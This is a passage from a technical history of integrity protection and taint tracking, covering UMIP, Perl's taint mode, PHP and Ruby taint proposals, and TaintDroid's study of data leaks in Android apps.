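Trusting a whole program is a crude way to make an exception. In *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, Li, Mao and Chen (2007) kept LOMAC's two levels and demotion but tried to make each exception as narrow as they could. They designed their system, UMIP, which also ran on Linux, to protect machines whose owners know little about security from network attackers who exploit bugs and from users who download the wrong thing.

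The UMIP paper uses `insmod`, a program that adds code to the kernel, to explain why a system should track history. An administrator at the keyboard has good reason to run it as root, but an attacker who has broken into a file server may also run it as root to hide his presence. The program and the user are the same in both cases, and only the chain of processes that led to it differs. UMIP reduces that chain to one bit, which records whether the process may have been contaminated.

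LOMAC exempts a trusted program from all demotion. UMIP splits this exemption into three permissions, for data from the network, messages from low processes on the same machine, and low files. `sshd` gets only the network permission, so it still drops if it reads a low file. Other programs drop as usual but can keep using particular files or powers. For example, `syslogd` stays high under LOMAC, so an attacker who takes it over can damage the whole system. Under UMIP it drops but can still write to the log directory, so the same attacker could ruin the logs but not the system programs.

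UMIP also separates a file's importance from the quality of its contents, which Biba combines in a single level. It determines importance from existing Unix file permissions, so by default a low process can write only to files that everyone can write to. A spare permission bit records whether a low process has written to a protected file under an exception. The system log can therefore be marked as contaminated, so that a high process is demoted if it reads the log, while remaining protected from other low processes. Only a high process running a special utility can clear the bit.

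Li and colleagues say that using existing permissions saves administrators from labeling files, whereas every LOMAC installation needs a mapping of files to levels. That criticism seems unfair, because LOMAC came with its 25 rules built in so that nobody would have to write any.

Li and colleagues' sample policy names 17 programs. `sshd` and the automatic updater `yum` can avoid demotion when they receive network data, and the text tools `vim` and `cat` can avoid it when they read low-integrity files. The other 13, mostly servers, get access to particular files or powers while at low integrity. They contrast such a policy with SELinux, a security system from the National Security Agency, which has thousands of rules on a typical machine.

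The exceptions still depend on unverified trust in programs. Li and colleagues say that UMIP treats programs as black boxes and does not justify trusting them. If an administrator opens a malicious file in `vim` and the file exploits a bug in the editor, the attacker's code runs at high integrity.

UMIP's developers tested its usability by running it on a Linux server with web, file-sharing and other services, which their own research group used for a few months. They report that it worked with the sample policy. This was a better trial than Fraser's 11-day one, but the people running the server had designed its policy, and they didn't count refusals or measure how hard a newcomer would find UMIP.

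The researchers tested UMIP's security by giving a simulated attacker a root shell over the network. The attacker tried to email out the file of password data, alter a user's web pages, and install two well-known rootkits, which are tools for hiding an intruder and keeping his access. All of these attempts failed with UMIP, while without it the attacker could install the rootkits and send out the password file. To check the rootkit result, the researchers also started the machine from a separate, clean system and compared fingerprints of all its files from before and after the attempts. None of the attacks used the policy's exceptions, for example by exploiting `sshd` itself, so the tests show that the default rule works but give little evidence about the weak points the policy leaves.

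The slowdown was about 3% over a general suite of Unix tests. Single reads and writes took 18% and 16% longer.

### Who used them

LOMAC lasted longest in FreeBSD. According to NAI Labs' project page, *LOMAC*, the code had entered FreeBSD's development branch, and a rewritten module first appeared in FreeBSD 5.0. Bellovin (2006), a security researcher at Columbia University, quotes an August 2006 message in which Watson still described the module as "quite experimental". FreeBSD 14.0 still included the module's manual page, *mac lomac.4* (2012), which shows that the module survived but not that many people turned it on.

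SLIM reached a test version of the Linux kernel in 2006 but never entered the main kernel. UMIP was a prototype with a planned code release. The large Linux distributions instead adopted SELinux or AppArmor, which rely on written policies for what a program may do. Li and colleagues point out that AppArmor does not track whether a process or file has been contaminated.

Integrity levels reached ordinary users with Windows Vista in 2007, but without demotion on reading. Windows gives each process a level when it starts, usually medium for a user's programs and high for an administrator's. By default a process can't write to anything with a higher level, so a browser running at low can't alter the user's documents. But a word processor running at medium can open a file the browser saved and stay at medium.

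Windows's policy is close to Biba's ring policy, except that a program file marked low-integrity starts as a low-integrity process. A Windows user never loses access to a document because of something his word processor has read, but if a malicious file exploits a bug in the word processor, the attacker can change anything the user's medium-integrity programs can change.

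## How Perl's taint mode marks and checks values

LOMAC and UMIP demote a whole process because the kernel can't follow what happens to data inside it. Scripts in the Perl programming language run inside an interpreter, a program that carries out each operation on the script's data. This lets the interpreter keep a mark on each value in taint mode.

### Scripts that work for strangers

Wall designed the checks for setuid scripts. A Unix program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it, but a setuid program runs with the rights of its owner. A setuid script owned by root can let ordinary users do one job that needs root's rights, such as clearing a stuck print queue. The user still chooses the script's arguments and much of the environment it runs in, so he can try to make it use those rights for something else.

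An attacker's easiest route is usually the shell. Perl scripts often build a command as text and pass it to the shell, where some characters have special meanings. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and begins another. A script might put a filename from the user after `wc -l`, which counts the lines in a file. If the user supplies `june.txt; rm -r /srv/reports`, the shell counts the lines and then deletes the directory. As in prompt injection, the author's text and an outsider's text arrive in one string.

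Web servers created the same problem without setuid. Under the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), a server starts a script to answer each request, and the script's input can come from anyone on the internet.

Wall (1989), in *Production perl 3.0 available*, announced Perl 3.0 in October 1989, and its manual already describes tainted data in setuid scripts. At first the checks ran in a separate program. O'Neill (1990), in *suidperl & taintperl*, asked a newsgroup what those two programs were for. Wall replied that `taintperl` was normal Perl plus the taint checks, which normal Perl left out only because they slowed it slightly. Users rarely had to start `taintperl` themselves, because normal Perl switched to it whenever a script was running setuid. `suidperl` did the same checks and also let setuid scripts run on machines whose kernels had disabled such scripts.

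According to Perl's *Version 5.000*, a list of changes, Perl 5 no longer had a separate `taintperl` program, and a new switch, `-T`, turned on tainting wherever it wasn't automatic. *Perl 5.0 Official Release Notice* (Wall, 1994) dates the release to 19 October 1994 and lists a new manual page on security, perlsec.

According to the perlsec page that ships with Perl 5.40.1, taint mode turns on automatically when a script's real and effective user IDs differ, or when its real and effective group IDs do. The real ID identifies who started the script and the effective ID determines whose rights it has, so a difference means the script is running with someone else's rights. A CGI script's IDs normally match, so its author has to turn on taint mode with `-T`. The page strongly recommends this for server programs and for anything that runs on someone else's behalf.

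Once on, taint mode stays on until the script ends. It can't start partway through because, as *Practical mod_perl* explains, by then it is too late to mark all the external data. Support for taint checks slows every Perl program a little, even with taint mode off. Since version 5.18, people who compile Perl themselves have been able to leave this support out.

### What receives a mark

In taint mode, Perl marks data from these sources:

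- command-line arguments and environment variables, which are settings that a process inherits from whoever started it
- everything the script reads from a file or the keyboard
- filenames from a directory listing, and the destinations of symbolic links (files that point to other files)
- data that other processes pass through shared memory or message queues
- the password, personal-details and login-shell fields of the system's list of users
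- locale information, which determines such things as which characters count as letters

Some of these are easy to overlook. A programmer may think of a directory listing as the computer's own data, but anyone who can create a file in that directory can name it `june.txt; rm -r *`.

Perl marks all data from outside the script as tainted, whoever wrote it, but not text that the author typed into the script. It ignores file ownership, so data from a configuration file that only root can change is as tainted as a stranger's upload. LOMAC would treat the first as high integrity and the second as low. Perl therefore distinguishes between sources less finely than LOMAC, though it tracks data inside a program more finely.

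### How marks spread

Perl tracks taint separately for each scalar value (a single string or number), so one array can hold both tainted and clean elements. When a script joins a tainted string to a clean one, the result is tainted, and so is anything the script later builds from that result.

Written in Biba's notation, with low for tainted and high for untainted, the general rule for an expression that reads the values v₁ to vₙ is

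il(result) = min(il(v₁), …, il(vₙ)).

Perl takes the same minimum as the low-water-mark rule, but over a single expression instead of the whole life of a process. Only the expression's result keeps the mark, so the script's next statement doesn't start at the low level.

The rule still marks too much, though on a smaller scale. In Perl, the value of `($arg, 23)` is 23, because a comma in this position discards what comes before it. If `$arg` is tainted, Perl's manual classes the resulting 23 as tainted too. It also classes `` $arg, `true` `` as insecure, but notes that it really isn't. That expression doesn't use the tainted value, and the command it runs, `true`, does nothing. Testing the inputs of every operator would be slow, so Perl marks an expression as tainted if the script has accessed any tainted value within it.

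Perl marks the value as tainted, not the variable that holds it. If a script copies the environment variable `PATH` into `$path`, `$path` is tainted. If the script then sets `PATH` to a fixed string and copies it again, `$path` is clean. Under Biba's rule, by contrast, a demoted subject had to start over to recover its integrity level.

### What stops the script

Perl checks the marks when a script is about to affect something outside itself. The script can't use tainted data in a command that starts a shell or changes files, directories or processes. The checked operations include `system` and `exec`, which run other programs, `unlink`, which deletes files, and `umask`, which sets the default permissions of new files. A script can use a tainted name to open a file for reading, but not for writing. If a check fails, the script stops with a fatal error such as "Insecure dependency".

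Perl's rule for commands given as lists has changed over the years. A script can give `system` a list instead of one string, as in `system "/bin/echo", $arg`, which passes the argument to the program without using a shell. The 1989 manual counted this as secure. It also counted `exec "sh", '-c', $foo` as secure, with the comment "alas", although that line starts a shell and gives it the user's text as a command. An older version of Perl's perlsec page still exempted lists from the check. The version that comes with Perl 5.40.1 classes both forms as insecure, because Perl cannot check what another program will do with the argument.

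A command can be dangerous even when the script's author wrote every word of it. Unix finds programs by searching the directories in `PATH`, which the user can set before the script starts. A malicious user could put his own program called `echo` in a directory and place that directory first in `PATH`. A setuid script that calls `echo` would then run his program with root's rights. Perl therefore refuses to start any other program until the script has set `PATH` itself. Every directory in `PATH` must be an absolute path and must not be writable by anyone except its owner and group.

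Programmers are often surprised that they can get the `PATH` error even after giving a program's full location, such as `/bin/echo`. Perl still checks `PATH` because that program might use it to find and start others. Perl also requires four other variables that affect shells, `IFS`, `CDPATH`, `ENV` and `BASH_ENV`, to be empty or untainted.

Untrusted code can also enter a program through the modules it loads. In taint mode, Perl ignores the environment variables that tell it where to look for modules, since a person running a script may not know they are set. It still accepts extra directories on the command line, where they are plainly visible.

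### A short script, line by line

The following script takes a filename from the user and counts the lines in that file. It runs with `-T`.

```perl
$ENV{'PATH'} = '/bin:/usr/bin';                   # 1
delete @ENV{'IFS', 'CDPATH', 'ENV', 'BASH_ENV'};  # 2
$dir  = '/srv/reports';                           # 3
$name = shift;                                    # 4
$path = "$dir/$name";                             # 5
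print "Counting $name\n";                         # 6
system "ls -l $dir";                              # 7
system "wc -l $path";                             # 8
```

Lines 1 and 2 replace or remove the settings that the user could have tampered with. Without these lines, the script would die at line 7. Line 3 stores a fixed string, which has no mark. Line 4 takes the user's argument, so `$name` is tainted. Line 5 joins `$name` to `$dir`, which taints `$path` but not `$dir`.

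Perl lets line 6 print the tainted name to the screen because it doesn't check what a script prints. Line 7 starts another program, but its command contains only the script author's text, so the directory listing appears. The command in line 8 contains `$path`, so Perl stops the script before any shell receives the user's text.

If Perl kept one mark for the whole script and applied the same checks, line 4 would have tainted everything, and line 7 would have failed too. Instead, Perl blocks only the command that the user could have influenced. A script can catch the error with `eval` and carry on, and `$dir` stays clean.

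The script also dies at line 8 if an honest user types `june.txt`, because the mark records only where the name came from, not whether it is harmless. The author has to check the name and remove the mark before the script can do its job.

The error is easier to understand than LOMAC's blank screen because it names the operation that failed. But it appears only when the script reaches that operation. By then line 7 has already run, and a longer script might have left a set of changes half finished. CGISecurity's *CGI/Perl Taint Mode FAQ* therefore advises web developers to test every execution path through a script. Otherwise, taint mode may stop a legitimate operation on an untested branch.

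Changes to Perl itself could also cause failures. When the developers fixed some taint leaks and omissions in a later Perl 5 release, they warned in Perl's notes that working scripts might break. The notes also describe a build option that kept most of the old behaviour, including its known insecurities.

### Documented gaps

Perl's perlsec page openly lists several places where the marks disappear or where nothing checks them.

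**Hash keys never carry a mark.** A hash is a table whose entries a script looks up by name, called a key. A script that counts how often users have asked for each file might store the counts in a hash with the filenames as keys. When it later runs `wc -l` on each key, Perl treats the filenames as clean, so a hostile one reaches the shell.

**A conditional expression doesn't pass on the mark of its condition.** In `$job = $answer eq 'yes' ? 'delete' : 'keep'`, the user's answer determines the value of `$job`, but `$job` is untainted. According to the manual, this is because the expression is shorthand for an ordinary `if` and `else`, each of which stores text that the author wrote. The user can only choose between the two words. The answer's effect on `$job` is an implicit flow, meaning that information passes through a decision instead of a copy.

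**Perl doesn't check the arguments of `print` and `syswrite`.** Most scripts report something about their input, so they would be hard to write if it did. A script must therefore use a clean name for a file it writes but can fill the file with anything. FIDES similarly requires a trusted recipient for a message but accepts an untrusted body. The exemption is less reasonable when the output goes somewhere that treats text as commands. A script can open a pipe to a shell with a fixed command and then `print` the user's text into it without breaking a rule.

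**Perl doesn't check the names of functions that a script chooses as it runs.** A script can store a function's name in a variable and call the function by that name. If the name comes from a web form, a stranger could pick `POSIX::system`, which runs external commands.

**Taint mode lets a script open a file for reading under a tainted name.** A setuid root script that opens and prints any file the user names will reveal files that only root may read. Neither the read nor the print triggers an error, because taint mode deals only with what outsiders can change.

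For this last gap, perlsec recommends limiting the rights of a whole process. The setuid script starts a second process, which permanently gives up the owner's rights and then opens the file. If the user has no right to read the file, the kernel refuses. Otherwise, the second process sends the contents to the first through a pipe, and Perl marks them as outside input.

### A careless author and a hostile user

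Biba's theorem holds even if an attacker wrote every program in the chain, but Perl's taint mode gives no such guarantee, and its developers never intended it to. According to Perl's manual, taint checking is most useful when you trust yourself not to have written a harmful program but don't trust its users. The mechanism is "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought", wording that has been in the manual since at least 1989.

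This makes the gaps less serious than they would be in an operating system. A malicious programmer could clean any value by using it as a hash key, but he doesn't need to, because he can run his script without `-T`. A hostile user can't add lines to the script, so he can exploit only the gaps that the author happened to leave within reach of his input. Taint mode can therefore catch many ordinary mistakes despite its known gaps.

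For code from a stranger, the manual mentions a different tool, the Safe module, which runs the code in a restricted compartment. The manual adds that Safe is not completely secure and that people who are really concerned about security should avoid it.

Taint mode treats all text in the script as the author's own, so it can't help if an attacker replaces the script itself. On many older versions of Unix, the kernel opened a setuid script to find out which interpreter it needed, and the interpreter then opened the script again by name. An attacker who swapped the file between the two opens could run his own code with the owner's rights. Newer systems avoid this by handing the interpreter the file the kernel has already opened.

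## How programmers removed taint marks

Before the line-counting script can accept `june.txt`, its author has to clear the mark on the name. Perl itself has no command for this. Instead, the script matches the value against a pattern and keeps the part that matched. Perl's manual gives an example, which would go between lines 4 and 5 of the script like this:

```perl
if ($name =~ /^([-\@\w.]+)$/) {
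    $name = $1;
} else {
    die "Bad data in '$name'";
}
```

The text between the slashes is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. `^` and `$` match the beginning and end of the value, so the whole value has to fit the pattern. The square brackets list the permitted characters: the hyphen, the at sign, the dot, and `\w`, which covers letters, digits and the underscore. The `+` means one or more of them. The round brackets capture the text that matches inside them, and Perl puts an untainted copy of that text in `$1`.

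The name `june.txt` contains only permitted characters, so the script copies it back into `$name` without the mark and line 8 runs. The name `june.txt; rm -r /srv/reports` contains a semicolon, which is not permitted, so the script dies before it builds any command. The manual advises listing the good characters rather than the bad ones because it is too easy to forget a bad one.

In Biba's notation, an expression normally gets the lowest level among its inputs. A capture is the exception:

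il(captured text) = high, whatever il(original text) was.

### The pattern that checks nothing

If the programmer replaces the square brackets and their contents with a single dot, the pattern becomes `/^(.+)$/`. A dot in a regular expression matches any character except a line break. The whole hostile filename now matches, so Perl copies it into `$1` without the taint mark. The manual calls this insecure but adds that "Perl doesn't check for that".

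Perl can't easily detect whether a pattern is a real check. Both matches succeed and fill `$1`, and for `june.txt` they capture the same text. Identifying the real check would require knowing which strings are harmful, which depends on what the script later does with the value. The pattern `.+` might be reasonable for a comment that the script only stores.

Perl usually removes the taint mark from text captured by a pattern, on the assumption that the programmer knew what they were doing when they wrote the pattern. But if the pattern contains `\w` and the script uses the machine's locale, the captured text stays tainted, because the locale determines which characters `\w` matches and is itself tainted.

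### Clearing a mark by accident

Programmers also use captures just to take text apart. This line splits an email address at the at sign:

```perl
($user, $host) = $address =~ /^(.*)\@(.*)$/;
```

Both halves come out untainted, although the programmer never meant to check them. Perl has a pragma that prevents this, an instruction that changes how Perl treats the code that follows. After `use re 'taint'`, text captured from a tainted string stays tainted. Perl's page on the `re` pragma recommends it where a match isn't meant to extract safe text. But it is off by default, so a programmer who doesn't know about it removes the taint mark with every capture from a tainted string.

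A failed match is also a risk because it leaves the old contents of `$1` in place. If a script tests whether an ID is a number and copies `$1` without checking that the match succeeded, it may get unmarked text from an earlier match. Bugzilla, a bug tracker written in Perl and used by Mozilla and others, had this mistake in its own functions for clearing taint marks. Its developers fixed it in three versions, according to Bugzilla's *Taint functions and $1*.

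Other programmers removed marks without matching a pattern. *Taint::Util* (Bjarmason, 2010) documents a module whose `untaint` function changes the mark directly. `untaint(%ENV)` clears every environment variable at once, including `PATH`, which Perl checks carefully. Bjarmason wrote it for people building their own regular-expression engines, who would otherwise have needed Perl's engine just to clear marks. A reviewer can find these calls by searching a program for `untaint`, whereas a capture that clears a mark looks like any other capture.

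### `trick_taint` in Bugzilla

Two functions in Bugzilla's code clear taint marks, but only one checks the value. `detaint_natural` matches the value against `/^([0-9]+)$/`, so only a whole number gets through. `trick_taint` matches it against `/^(.*)$/s`, which accepts any string because the final `s` lets the dot match line breaks too.

The *Bugzilla::Util* documentation for Red Hat's version of Bugzilla says `trick_taint` is only for values that a programmer has already checked in some other way. Some of the code follows this advice. The function that validates IPv6 addresses splits an address into chunks and tests each one, which would be awkward to do with a single pattern, then calls `trick_taint` on the whole address. The email check matches an address against two patterns and checks its length and character set before calling `trick_taint`.

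So a pattern that matches anything isn't always careless. A reader has to look at the lines before it to tell, which makes careless untainting hard to count automatically. I found no survey of how many Perl programs used taint mode or how often programmers cleared marks without checking the data. The Bugzilla developers' records cover one long-lived project and are mostly recollection and argument.

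Taint marks appear to have caught real faults in Bugzilla. Baetz (2015), in *Taint mode*, recalled finding a "huge number" of security issues when he added taint mode to the program, even though the developers had already audited the code. He was answering a colleague, Gervase Markham, who reported a proposal to turn taint mode off. Markham said it slowed the program, kept breaking other people's modules and added little, since Bugzilla now sent most user input to the database separately from the query. LpSolit, another developer, agreed with Baetz that a built-in safeguard was worth keeping.

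Five months later the security researcher Rubin tested the point. *Providing a condition as an ID to the webservice* describes how he sent Bugzilla a small data structure where it expected an ID. The structure contained SQL, the language of database queries, and Bugzilla put it straight into a query. Rubin thought the attack had succeeded against Mozilla's own site, because the server sometimes responded as if it had. Mozilla's developers investigated and concluded that the taint check had stopped the query every time and that the odd responses had another cause, but they still fixed the fault. Rubin replied that many sites turned taint mode off, mainly so that plugins would work, but he gave no figures.

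Mozilla's site eventually dropped taint mode as well. In *Removed useless trick_taint() and untaint() calls*, dylan explains that the web framework Mojolicious doesn't support it and that Perl's public module archive doesn't support it well. With taint mode off, the calls that cleared marks did nothing, so he deleted them.

### Safe for what?

Perl keeps only one taint bit for each value. Once a script clears that bit, even after a proper check, the value counts as clean for every purpose, including those the check didn't cover.

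Suppose a script accepts a customer's surname if it contains only letters, digits, spaces and apostrophes. `O'Reilly` has to pass. But so does `x' OR '1`, and if the script puts that between quotation marks in a database query, the query becomes

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'
```

In MySQL the second half is always true, so the query returns every customer. The same text would be harmless on a web page. A function that makes text safe for a web page by converting its angle brackets leaves semicolons in place, and those can be dangerous in a shell command.

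bbaetz, in *Using taint checking to prevent XSS attacks*, tried to deal with this in Bugzilla. XSS, or cross-site scripting, is an attack that gets a site to send the attacker's script to other people's browsers. His patch checked marks when Bugzilla wrote a page, and he wanted a filter to clear the mark only if it suited that kind of page. The first version caught little, since nearly everything on an ordinary page came from the database. Years before, in bbaetz, in *Disable DBI taint mode in processmail*, he had called marking the database's output useless because Bugzilla had to trust its own database. The XSS proposal is still open, with nobody assigned to it.

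### Several marks in PHP

PHP, a language for building web pages, nearly got a single taint bit like Perl's. Venema's *Run-time taint support proposal* (2006) suggested an optional check that would stop a script when it passed unclean input to a sensitive function. Venema wanted the check to teach programmers to clean their data. Unlike Bugzilla, it would also have marked database results as tainted, because an attacker's text can sit in a database until a page displays it.

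In Venema's design for PHP, the output of a cleaning function such as `htmlentities()` was untainted. Testing a value did not remove its mark, because PHP couldn't reliably detect whether the programmer meant the test as a security check. Venema knew that programmers might use the wrong cleaning function, but forcing them to use the right one would have required several kinds of mark, which he considered impractical.

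Ilia Alshanetsky, another PHP developer, objected that a string could go through `htmlspecialchars()`, which protects web pages, and then into `exec()`, which runs commands, without raising an error. He also thought somebody would have to classify more than 5,000 PHP functions and was bound to miss some. Stanislav Malyshev proposed making every unclassified function refuse tainted data. That would have closed the gaps, but Alshanetsky replied that it would break every existing application. He compared the idea to `safe_mode`, an earlier PHP feature that in his view had given people a false sense of security.

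By June 2008 Venema had changed his mind about several marks. His new design, published by PHP (2008) as *Taint support for PHP*, gave each value a set of them:

| Mark | Where PHP checks it | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | Writing a web page | `htmlspecialchars()` or `htmlentities()` |
| Shell | Running a shell command | `escapeshellarg()` or `escapeshellcmd()` |
| MySQL | Sending a database query | `mysql_real_escape_string()` and a similar function |
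| Self | Choosing code to run or a file to open | An explicit call to `untaint()` |

Data from the web arrives with all of these marks. If a script cleans a string for a web page and then passes it to a shell, the shell mark remains, so PHP can warn the programmer and suggest a suitable cleaning function. Converting text to a number removes every mark except the last, because a number can't contain harmful punctuation but can still select the wrong thing.

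A missing conversion triggers the warning even when there is no attack, so ordinary test data is enough to expose a fault. Venema found that the feature added only 0.5% to 1.5% to the processor time of PHP's own test suite, and that a benchmark made almost entirely of loops took 2% longer. Neither test was much like a real website, as he partly acknowledged.

Even with several marks, a programmer would call plain `untaint($data)` after a custom check, which cleared the value for all uses. Venema admitted this was imperfect. The proposal remained an inactive draft, though a separate taint extension for PHP appeared.

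When PHP's developers discussed the idea again in 2015, Ferrara (2015), in *taint*, opposed building any form of it into the language. One of his examples was a query ending in `WHERE bar =` followed by the user's input, with no quotation marks. MySQL's escaping function protects text inside quotation marks, so it leaves `1 OR 1=1` unchanged, and the query matches every row. The mark is still removed because the script called the approved function. Shell commands have a similar problem. A command and an argument need different escaping functions, but either function clears Venema's shell mark.

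Ferrara also predicted that inexperienced programmers would write one `sanitize` function that applied every kind of escaping at once, or call `untaint()` to "silence the errors". He accepted that taint checks could help an experienced reviewer find faults, and suggested leaving them in an extension. His prediction about novices is plausible, but he offered no data to support it. The failure in the MySQL example doesn't depend on how many programmers make the mistake.

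### Ruby takes the marks out

Ruby adopted Perl's idea. It marked objects from outside the program as tainted, and a program could clear the mark by calling `untaint`, without having to match the data against a pattern. The `$SAFE` setting determined which operations Ruby refused. Level 1 was close to Perl's taint mode, while level 4 was meant to confine code that the programmer didn't trust.

In 2013 Ruby's developers removed $SAFE level 4. Maeda, in *Remove $SAFE*, called it a pseudo sandbox, vulnerable by design, that people mistook for a real one. At least one user outside the project had been running third-party plugins at level 4 in his application since about 2006. That user wanted protection from buggy plugins and said he wouldn't have trusted level 4 against malicious ones.

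In the same discussion, Charles Nutter, who worked on another implementation of Ruby, argued that the lower levels required every new function to check the marks, and that a single omission left a hole. In some cases, removing the checks had made small operations 10–15% faster. He thought permissions should belong to the running code, so that whether a thread could evaluate new code would not depend on the data it handled. This is closer to LOMAC's approach than to Perl's, although his permissions would not have changed with what the thread read.

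Nathan Zook defended level 1. He blamed recent break-ins at sites using Rails, a Ruby web framework, on its developers' failure to turn the setting on. With it on, he argued, Ruby would have refused to run the attackers' text as code. Nutter wasn't sure the setting would have helped. Zook also doubted that developers would manage finer permissions, because in his experience they disabled a security mechanism when they found it had caused an error.

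Level 1 lasted until 2019, when Naruse, in *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*, proposed removing the whole mechanism. It took a lot of work to maintain, and its flaws had caused several vulnerabilities. Naruse also pointed out that Rack, the standard link between Ruby web servers and applications, didn't mark its input, so a web application could turn on the checks and find nothing tainted. Naruse gave no usage figures to support the claim that nobody used the feature any more, but hardly anyone in the discussion defended the feature.

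Removing Ruby's taint checking took work in about 25 separate code repositories, and Evans had the final patch ready in November 2019 (*Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*). In Ruby 2.7, `taint` and `untaint` still exist but do nothing, and every object counts as untainted (Saeloun, *Ruby 2.7 removes taint checking mechanism*, 2020). A program that sets `$SAFE` gets a warning but no protection. Under the agreed plan, Ruby 3.0 would drop the warning and treat `$SAFE` as an ordinary variable.

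## TaintDroid and tracking inside phone apps

Perl's taint mode lets programmers guard against the users of their scripts, whereas phone users have to guard against the strangers who wrote their apps. In 2010 an Android user could give a weather app permission to read her location, but she couldn't then tell whether the app sent it to a weather service, an advertiser or anyone else.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) presented a modified version of Android that showed where private data went. TaintDroid marks private data when Android hands it to an app. It follows the marks as the app copies and combines the data, and checks them when the app sends something over the network. Developers don't have to change their apps. When marked data leaves the phone, TaintDroid records the kind of data, the app that sent it and the destination, but doesn't stop the transfer. Users could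 consult these records, as could security companies looking for misbehaving apps.

### Variables, messages, files and native code

Earlier researchers had tracked data through a whole computer by simulating its processor and following every instruction. The tracking alone made programs 2 to 20 times slower, which is too slow for everyday use on a phone. Developers wrote Android apps in Java, and each app ran inside its own copy of an interpreter called Dalvik. Enck and colleagues could therefore track data inside the interpreter, as Perl does, instead of simulating the processor.

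But an app's data also passes through places the interpreter can't see into. TaintDroid uses a different granularity for each:

| Where the data is | What carries one set of marks |
|---|---|
| The app's own code | Each variable |
| A message between apps | The whole message |
| Storage | The whole file |
| Native code, which runs directly on the processor | The result of each function call |

TaintDroid tracks a location reading through messages, app variables and files. Android's location service gets the reading from the satellite receiver, marks it, and sends it to a weather app in a message that carries the mark. When the app unpacks the message, the interpreter puts the mark on the app's variables and tracks them from there. If the app saves the reading to a file, the file gets the mark, and so does anything the app later reads from that file.

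TaintDroid keeps 32 taint bits for each value, compared with Perl's one, so it can record separately whether a value came from the location service, the microphone or the address book.

### The rules inside the interpreter

Write τ(a) for the set of marks on a variable a, and ∅ for the empty set. The main rules are:

- If the app sets a to a fixed value, τ(a) ← ∅.
- If it copies b to a, τ(a) ← τ(b).
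- If it calculates a = b op c, where op is an operation such as addition, τ(a) ← τ(b) ∪ τ(c).

The symbol ∪ means the union of two sets. If b has the location mark and c has the phone-number mark, a gets both. Like the minimum in Biba's rule, the union gives the result every restriction that applied to its inputs. As in Perl, the marks disappear when the app overwrites the variable with an unmarked value.

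TaintDroid keeps only one set of marks for each array (a numbered list of values). Storing b in array A adds b's marks to the whole array: τ(A) ← τ(A) ∪ τ(b). If an app stores a harmless number and a latitude in the same array, the harmless number is marked as a location when the app reads it back. Enck and colleagues accepted this over-tainting to save memory. Java stores text in arrays, and the characters in one piece of text should nearly always have the same marks anyway.

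When an app reads position i of the array, the result also gets the marks on i. Programs often convert text by looking up each character in a table, for example to turn "a" into "A". The table contains nothing private, so without this rule an app could remove the marks from a private message by capitalising it.

Java's handling of small numbers could have made TaintDroid lose marks. Java sometimes wraps a number in an object, and for each number from −128 to 127, Android reuses one object throughout an app. If an app wraps a marked 1, it receives a reference to the shared object for 1, whose contents have no mark. TaintDroid therefore marks the reference as well, and adds the reference's marks to the number when the app reads it back out.

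### Messages and code it can't see into

Android apps exchange data in messages called parcels. TaintDroid marks each parcel with the union of the marks on its contents, and every value the receiving app takes out gets all of them. This reduces overhead compared with marking each item, and it also improves security, because the receiver decides how to interpret the bytes in a parcel. If the sender packs a series of separate numbers, a hostile receiver can unpack the same bytes as a single piece of text. If only the individual numbers were marked, the receiver could get the contents without all the marks. A mark on the whole parcel applies however the receiver unpacks it.

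TaintDroid can't follow data inside native code, which includes Android's graphics and mathematical routines. It therefore assumes that every input affected the output and gives the result the union of the arguments' marks. This is correct for a cosine function, but if a function ignores one of its arguments, the result gets a mark it shouldn't have. FIDES makes the same assumption about a language model's output.

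The assumption fails when a function can pass data on in other ways, such as changing an object that the app uses later. Android 2.1 had 2,844 functions of the main native type, and the simple rule covered the 913 that used no objects. Enck and colleagues described the data flow for the others by hand as needed, so some functions could still lose marks.

### Marks that apps can't remove

Android's code adds and reads marks through a small library. The library has no function for clearing marks, because an app could use it on data it wanted to steal. Unlike Perl's taint mode, TaintDroid treats the author of the code as the possible attacker, so it also stops apps from loading their own native code, which could tamper with the marks directly. In early 2010, fewer than 4% of 1,100 popular free apps contained such code.

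As a result, TaintDroid still flags data that an app has made safer. One app in the study sent a hash of the phone's identifier, a scrambled version that doesn't reveal the number. TaintDroid flagged the app like the others, and the researchers had to decide for themselves that it had handled the identifier carefully.

An app can still leak data undetected through implicit flows, which TaintDroid doesn't track. TaintDroid also loses track of data that leaves the phone and comes back. If an app sends a location to a server and the server replies with the name of the town, the name arrives without a location mark.

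### What 30 apps sent

In May 2010, Enck and colleagues tested 30 apps chosen at random from 358 popular free ones, all of which could use the internet and at least one of the location, camera and microphone. They used each app's features by hand, for about 100 minutes in total. The apps made 1,130 network connections, and TaintDroid flagged 105 of them.

The researchers judged 37 of the 105 flagged cases clearly legitimate. These came from Google's map software, which has to send a location to fetch the right map. TaintDroid was correct to flag them, since private data did leave the phone, but a taint mark can't show whether the user wanted that.

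Of the 30 apps, 15 sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers without asking. Only two of these showed a licence agreement when first opened, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Some sent the location even when they displayed no advertisement. Two apps sent the phone number and the identifiers from the SIM card. One of them did this every time the phone started, even before the user had first opened the app. In total, 20 of the apps handled private data in ways the researchers found suspicious.

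The team also recorded the network traffic separately to check the flags. Eleven of the 15 apps sent locations as readable text, which was easy to confirm. The other four used an unreadable binary format, so the evidence was that each app had received a marked location and then logged that it was sending a report to an analytics company. That evidence is reasonable, but the first half of it came from TaintDroid's own marks. The researchers reported no false alarms apart from those caused by one kind of data, which they had to stop tracking. They acknowledged that TaintDroid might have missed leaks, which they couldn't check without the apps' source code.

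A longer 2014 article by Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, also titled *TaintDroid*, reported a September 2012 repeat of the 30-app test. Ten of the apps had disappeared from the market. Two of the other 20 crashed because their new versions needed their own native code, which TaintDroid still did not load. About the same proportion of the tested apps as before appeared to misuse private data.

Individual apps had changed a good deal, however. Eight of the 15 that had sent locations to advertising or analytics companies were still available, and the researchers saw only three of those do it again. Five apps that hadn't sent the phone's identifier without consent in 2010 now did. The researchers cautioned that their manual testing might not have triggered all of an app's code for sending data.

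The repeat also found a leak that was probably an accident. Astrid, a to-do list app, sent address-book entries to two outside companies when a user put a contact into the name of a task. The contact had kept its mark after becoming part of an ordinary task name.

### The cost of tracking

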